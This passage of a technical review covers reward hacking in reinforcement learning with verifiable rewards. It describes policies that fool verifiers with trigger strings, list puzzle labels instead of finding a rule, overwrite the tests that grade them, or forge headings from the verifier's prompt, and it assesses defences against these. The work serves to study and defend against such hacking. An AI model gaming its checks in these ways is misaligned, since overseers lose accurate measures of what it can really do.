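Projection made training faster but did not improve the final result. After five rounds with every accepted response audited, accuracy was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without it. The team did not compare either version with simply giving audited hacks a reward of zero. When the audit covers every accepted response, this is the same as training with a perfect verifier.

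A new exploit in a mathematical run would be much harder to correct. In this case the policy already hacked in 39% of its responses, so a few audits found many hacks. If only 1% of responses were hacked, 72 audits would find fewer than one hack on average, and the correction needs at least one labelled hack.

Labelling mistakes could also do more damage than in an ordinary audit. The experiment scaled each correction to at least the size of the ordinary update, no matter how few hacks the audit found. If an oracle wrongly flagged one correct answer in a batch with no hacks, the policy would take a full-sized step away from that answer. The experiment used exact labels, so it didn't test this risk.

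Another method needs no labels for individual responses. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used pairs of contrasting sentences to find a direction associated with shortcuts in a policy's internal activity. Training then reduced the advantage of rollouts that scored high along that direction. For the model that had hacked in 99.9% of its responses, this lowered the rate to 24.9% and raised the share of solved problems from 1.2% to 12.0%. The method requires access to the model's internals and some idea of what the shortcut looks like.

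### Using an oracle on some of the steps

Egashira and colleagues tested using a perfect verifier periodically, which doesn't require anyone to detect the exploit first. Using it every tenth step was enough to ensure that training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but it slowed a collapse only slightly. Preventing the collapse required using it every second step.

In most cases the flawed verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 1, and the policy learned to combine the trigger with correct arithmetic. Once every response contained the trigger, the flawed verifier accepted all of them, so every advantage was zero on the steps that used it. From then on, the policy learned only from the steps with the perfect verifier, so progress was slow but in the right direction.

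Collapse is harder to prevent because the programming keyword replaced the arithmetic. Nine consecutive flawed steps probably did more damage than one good step could repair, and even a perfect verifier can reward few answers once correct ones have nearly disappeared.

The schedule requires many trusted labels. With 256 rollouts per step, a 500-step run needs 12,800 labels if the oracle marks every tenth step and 64,000 if it marks every second one. A program can easily supply these for sums, but for harder mathematics they would have to come from people or an expensive model.

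These labels can also serve as audits if the designer runs the ordinary verifier on the same rollouts. If the verifier accepts half of them, each oracle step provides 128 audited acceptances. With perfect labels and a hacked share of 1%, three such steps give at least a 95% chance of finding a hack, so running the oracle every tenth step would probably reveal the exploit within about 30 steps. The designer could then patch the verifier instead of running the oracle every second step.

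## Whether hardened verifiers hold against stronger policies and longer runs

After a clean training run, a designer knows that one policy did not exploit the verifier within a certain number of steps. A larger policy might, and so might the same policy after another thousand steps. A claim that a verifier is robust therefore has to state its conditions, for example as

Pr(q_t − q_0 ≤ ε for every step t up to T) ≥ 1 − δ

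Here q_t is the hacked share at step t, ε is the largest rise the designer will tolerate, T is the length of the run and δ is the accepted risk of failure. The claim applies to one starting policy, one set of problems and one training recipe. If each step uses N rollouts, the policy tries N × T responses against the verifier, and this total is a measure of search effort. The formula uses the rise in the hacked share because errors that the policy never learns to exploit can keep the share itself high. In Zhang's programming runs, the share was about 15% throughout.

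The number of runs matters too. Even if a verifier failed in 26% of runs, ten clean runs in a row would happen one time in 20. By the same standard, a single clean run rules out only failure rates above 95%.

### The tests so far

Gupta and Joshi's survey includes seven studies that tested defences during training, and they note that each covers one task or a few models. The table lists runs in which a defence mostly held. One is from *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), which is also the source of the logic puzzles in which policies listed labels instead of finding a rule. For Huang and colleagues, the table gives the longest reported run with each verifier.

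| Defence | Study | Policy size | Steps | Rollouts per run | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | Huang and colleagues | 7B | 700 | 5.7 million | 1 | no exploit seen |
| Rules, then General-Verifier | Huang and colleagues | 7B | 700 | 5.7 million | 1 | no exploit seen |
| Rules, then xVerify | Huang and colleagues | 7B | 550 | 4.5 million | 1 | no exploit seen |
| Verifier hardened on known exploits | Li and colleagues | 0.5B | 500 | 8,000 | 20 | no collapses, some false positives |
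| Verifier updated at every step | Hong and colleagues | 1B and 1.5B | 195 | 1.6 million | 2 | no exploit seen |
| Stricter logic verifier | Helff and colleagues | 7B | 500 | – | 1 | no exploit seen |
| Correction from audits | *Verifier Errors in RLVR* | 0.5B | 20 | 320 | 5 | 1.7% of responses accepted but wrong |

The policies in the table have at most seven billion parameters, and the runs lasted at most 700 steps. Only the studies with half-billion-parameter policies included repeated runs.

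The studies differed far more in how many responses the policy wrote than in how many steps it trained for. Huang and colleagues' policy had written about 3.7 million responses by the time it broke their fine-tuned verifier, near step 450. Each run against Li and colleagues' hardened verifier had 8,000. A trigger that a policy writes once in 100,000 responses has only an 8% chance of appearing in 8,000, but would appear about 37 times in 3.7 million. With the unhardened verifier, half of the short runs on MATH collapsed, so runs of this length can expose common exploits, but they are a weak test for rare ones.

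Some exploits also took hold late. In a study described earlier, the policy took 478 steps to find one planted bias. Most of the tests in the table ended by about that step, so they could not detect an exploit that takes twice as long to appear.

Evidence from longer runs comes mainly from rewards that don't use reference answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a reward based on the policy's certainty in its own answers, which held for 150 steps in one study but collapsed in longer runs elsewhere. Another study tested several rewards computed from the policy's own outputs, and all of them eventually collapsed, by roughly step 1,000 even in the most stable settings. A verifier with reference answers may last longer because it has an independent source of truth, but a test of it could also end too early to show a collapse.

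The tests also cover few model families. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. In one of these studies, policies could overwrite the tests that graded their programs. Researchers first trained six models on sample solutions, 1.2% of which contained this hack. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B resisted. Without the initial training on samples, two of eight models learned to hack, and their performance only levelled off. A verifier that held against one policy may therefore fail against a successor that learned from a hacked run.

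### A deterministic verifier exploited after 250 steps

Helff and colleagues provide the clearest case of an exploit that appeared well into a run. Their verifier was rule-based. In each puzzle, the model is given descriptions of trains and their cars, with each train labeled eastbound or westbound, and must find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car".

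The weaker verifier applies the submitted rule to the same trains and accepts it if every label is correct. A list of the eastbound trains passes this test without explaining anything. The stricter verifier first gives every train and car a new name. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names fails.

The team trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with each verifier. The gap between reward and true performance described earlier appeared only in the run with the weaker verifier, and only after about step 250. An audit at step 200 would therefore probably have found no gap.

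Helff and colleagues also gave 1,000 puzzles to a range of released models and counted shortcuts, meaning answers that passed the weaker test but failed the stricter one. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Solved, hardest quarter of puzzles | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
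| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 |

About 92% of shortcuts came from the harder half of the puzzles. When GPT-5 mini reasoned for longer, it solved more puzzles properly but also took more shortcuts.

The effect of longer training is less certain. OLMo-3.1 had more reinforcement learning than OLMo-3 and took 13 shortcuts, while OLMo-3 took none. But OLMo-3.1 also solved fewer of the easiest puzzles, 81% against 99%, so the two models may differ in other ways. Helff and colleagues call shortcuts specific to models trained with RLVR, but two of the OLMo models had that training and took none, and OpenAI has not published how it trained GPT-5. The two controlled runs are better evidence that a weak verifier can cause models to take shortcuts, though neither run was repeated.

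The main lesson for mathematics is that a verifier can follow its rules perfectly and still be exploitable if the rules test less than the task requires. The policy could pass the weaker test by copying the labels from the question. Most mathematical problems don't include the answer, so they offer nothing similar to copy, and Helff and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to mathematics.

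If a question gives the first four terms of a sequence and asks for a formula, a verifier that tests only those terms accepts any formula that fits them, however contrived. Testing further terms that the question doesn't show would catch most of these formulas. A verifier that tests symbolic equality could have a related weakness. If the question asks for the value of an expression, the verifier could accept the expression itself, copied unevaluated, because it equals the correct answer. Requiring a single number as the answer, where the problem has one, prevents this.

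### Stronger policies and harder problems

A stronger policy can write more kinds of response, so it has more ways to reach a trigger. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy's limited range explains why their original small model was not exploited during training, even though it failed their probe. But a stronger policy also solves more problems without exploits, so it has less to gain from them. GPT-5 took far fewer shortcuts than GPT-5 nano.

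Li and colleagues compared two sizes of policy against the same unhardened verifier on MATH. Three runs with a seven-billion-parameter policy produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives, and precision averaged 85%. In the ten runs described earlier, the half-billion-parameter policy averaged 655 false positives and 52.5% precision. The median numbers of false positives were almost the same, at 164 for the larger policy and 168 for the smaller, so the larger policy's apparent advantage came from the runs in which the smaller one collapsed. Half of the smaller policy's runs collapsed, and at that rate three runs would all avoid collapse one time in eight by chance. The team did not train the larger policy against the hardened verifier.

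How hard the problems are for the policy probably matters more than the policy's size. If a trigger works 30% of the time, the policy gains nothing by using it on a problem it solves 80% of the time, but on a problem it solves 2% of the time, the trigger yields 15 times the expected reward of an honest attempt. Designers tend to give stronger policies harder problems, which restores the incentive to exploit the verifier. A hardened verifier that resisted exploitation on easy word problems should therefore be tested again when the problems change, even if the policy stays the same.

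### When wrong answers become harder to recognise

Even without an exploit, a verifier may make more mistakes as the policy improves. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Variation in Verification* for verifiers that judge a solution by reading it, without a reference answer. They had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions. The mathematical part used 2,347 problems from eight benchmarks.

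In the comparison mentioned earlier, Qwen2.5-72B recognised 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. J could therefore be at most 0.68 for the weaker model and 0.17 for the stronger one, even if the verifier accepted every correct solution. The comparison used only problems where every model had written at least one wrong solution, so the stronger model's errors did not simply come from a different set of problems.

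Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the kind of mistake stronger models make. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other surface errors. A strong model may miss a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the solution looks sound. A separate model that searched the solutions for surface errors found fewer of them as the solvers got stronger. On solutions from strong models, GPT-4o, the larger verifier, was little more useful as a filter than Qwen2.5-7B.

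A reference answer removes much of this difficulty. If the reference answer is 12 and the policy writes 14, the verifier can reject the solution however well argued it is. The verifier also doesn't need to solve the problem itself. Zhou and colleagues found verifiers trying to do so in their reasoning, and on hard problems 39% of the wrongly rejected solutions involved a mistake in the verifier's own answer.

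The drop could still matter for a verifier that reads the whole solution alongside the reference answer, because a persuasive argument may influence it. The drop matters most for proofs, which have no short answer to compare. Gupta and Joshi call the drop a hypothesis for verifiers with reference answers, since the main evidence comes from verifiers without them. Zhou and colleagues also compared different models on a fixed test rather than following one policy through training.

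*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that exploitation of the verifier grew during training, though in medicine and science rather than mathematics. The verifier graded responses against a list of criteria, and three frontier models served as a more trusted standard. Stronger verifiers substantially reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it. Gupta and Joshi give figures for what appears to be the same medical experiment. With a weak verifier, the share of newly credited criteria that the response did not really meet rose from 39% to 65%, while there was no such trend with a strong verifier.

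### Fresh exploits against hardened verifiers

After hardening their verifiers, Li and colleagues repeated their search with a different random seed and two general-purpose models. They found 3,954 strings that the first search had not. The table shows the share of problems on which each hardened verifier accepted at least one of these new strings.

| Hardened verifier | Original test | Fresh strings |
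|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge, strings used equally often | 32.3% | 31.0% |
| Omni-Judge, classes used equally often | 10.0% | 12.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.5% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.4% | 10.3% |

The last row shows the verifier that survived all 20 training runs. On GSM8K alone, at least one of the new strings fooled it on 19% of problems. Its near-zero rate on one set of unfamiliar exploits therefore did not carry over to the next set.

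The rise may look worse than it is, because the new pool was much larger (the original test for Omni-Judge used 572 strings) and a larger pool by itself tends to raise the rates. The rates also don't measure how well any single string works. If each problem requires a different string, a policy would have trouble learning to use them.

The team also searched for strings that would fool two hardened verifiers, using the verifiers' own predictions of likely text. All 50 attempts on Omni-Judge and all 807 on Qwen3-30B-A3B failed. But this kind of search had produced few general exploits for Omni-Judge even before hardening, so the result is weak evidence of safety. The fresh strings came from other models, and a policy in training is also a different model from its verifier.

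Li and colleagues did not test whether several rounds of search and hardening would lower the rates further. They also did not train a policy that started out writing the fresh strings, which would show whether a 10% weakness is enough for an exploit to spread.

### Why General-Verifier survived one study and failed another

How robust a verifier appears depends heavily on the setup. Huang and colleagues' policy never exploited General-Verifier, but all five of Li and colleagues' runs with it collapsed.

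| | Huang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct |
| What the verifier reads | extracted answer | whole response |
| Rules applied first | yes | no |
| Rollouts per run | up to 5.7 million | 8,000 |
| Runs exploited | 0 of 3 | 5 of 5 |

Search effort can't explain the difference, because the exploit appeared in the runs with far fewer rollouts. Applying rules first probably doesn't explain it either, because the wrong answers that the rules reject still go to the model.

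The verifier's input is a better explanation, since General-Verifier can't complete an unfinished solution when it sees only an extracted answer. The policies probably contributed too. A seven-billion-parameter model with room for 8,192 tokens should finish most of its solutions, whereas the smaller policy solved few problems and had more to gain from any shortcut. Nobody has tested these factors separately, so their individual effects are unknown.

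Extracting the answer may not be enough protection. Li and colleagues also tested General-Verifier with answers that imitated the headings of its prompt. At least one of ten such answers fooled it on 32% of MATH problems but only 1% of GSM8K problems. The fake headings were in the answer field, so an extraction rule that allows long, multi-line answers might let them through. Limiting the answer's length and form would block many of them.

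### Exact comparison of short answers

A verifier that requires a single boxed integer and compares it exactly with the reference answer accepts the same one value however long the policy searches. A policy that ignores the question can earn at most

max over k of P(reference answer = k)

on average, whatever its strength and however many steps it trains for.

A policy can beat the limit by using clues in the question instead of solving it. For example, if a question asks for the remainder when a number is divided by five, a guess is right about one time in five. Three-digit integer answers make guessing harder because there are many possible answers, and their simple format makes exact comparison easier.

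The argument holds only if the code does what the designer intended and the policy can't alter it. If both are true, exact comparison is the method most likely to hold up over long runs. The 700-step run with rules alone is consistent with this, although it used Math-Verify, which is more lenient than the rule described here.

### Formal proof and the statement it proves

Formal proof extends exact verification to problems that have no short answer. The policy writes its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. The kernel rejects any proof with a missing step, so the policy can't earn a reward through confident wording or a plausible gap.

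Gupta and Joshi point out that the kernel certifies only the formal statement, which may not match the intended problem. If the statement accidentally includes two contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them and the proof is trivial. Smaller mistakes can also change the problem. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so a statement that looks right on paper may mean something else in code.

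Such faults are common enough to matter. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them with mechanical proof. Some statements were vacuous, which made scores too high, and others were unprovable, which made scores too low. The audit also found loopholes in the code around the kernel. A faulty statement, like a wrong reference answer, affects one problem, but a policy could exploit a loophole in that code on every problem.

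The gap is harder to control when a model translates problems and answers into Lean automatically. In one such system that Gupta and Joshi describe, 84.5% of accepted answers were correct, and the rest were wrong even though their proofs were valid. Its developers used it to decide whether to trust the policy's majority answer as a label. One policy trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on the true answers. The mistranslations evidently did little harm there, as one would expect if the policy had not learned to cause them.

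If the policy writes the formal statement as well as the proof, it could learn to choose statements that are easier than the original problem. The statement should therefore come from a source that training doesn't reward, and a person should compare a sample of statements with the original problems. Requiring formal proof also produces many false negatives, because a correct solution gets no reward until the policy can write it in Lean.
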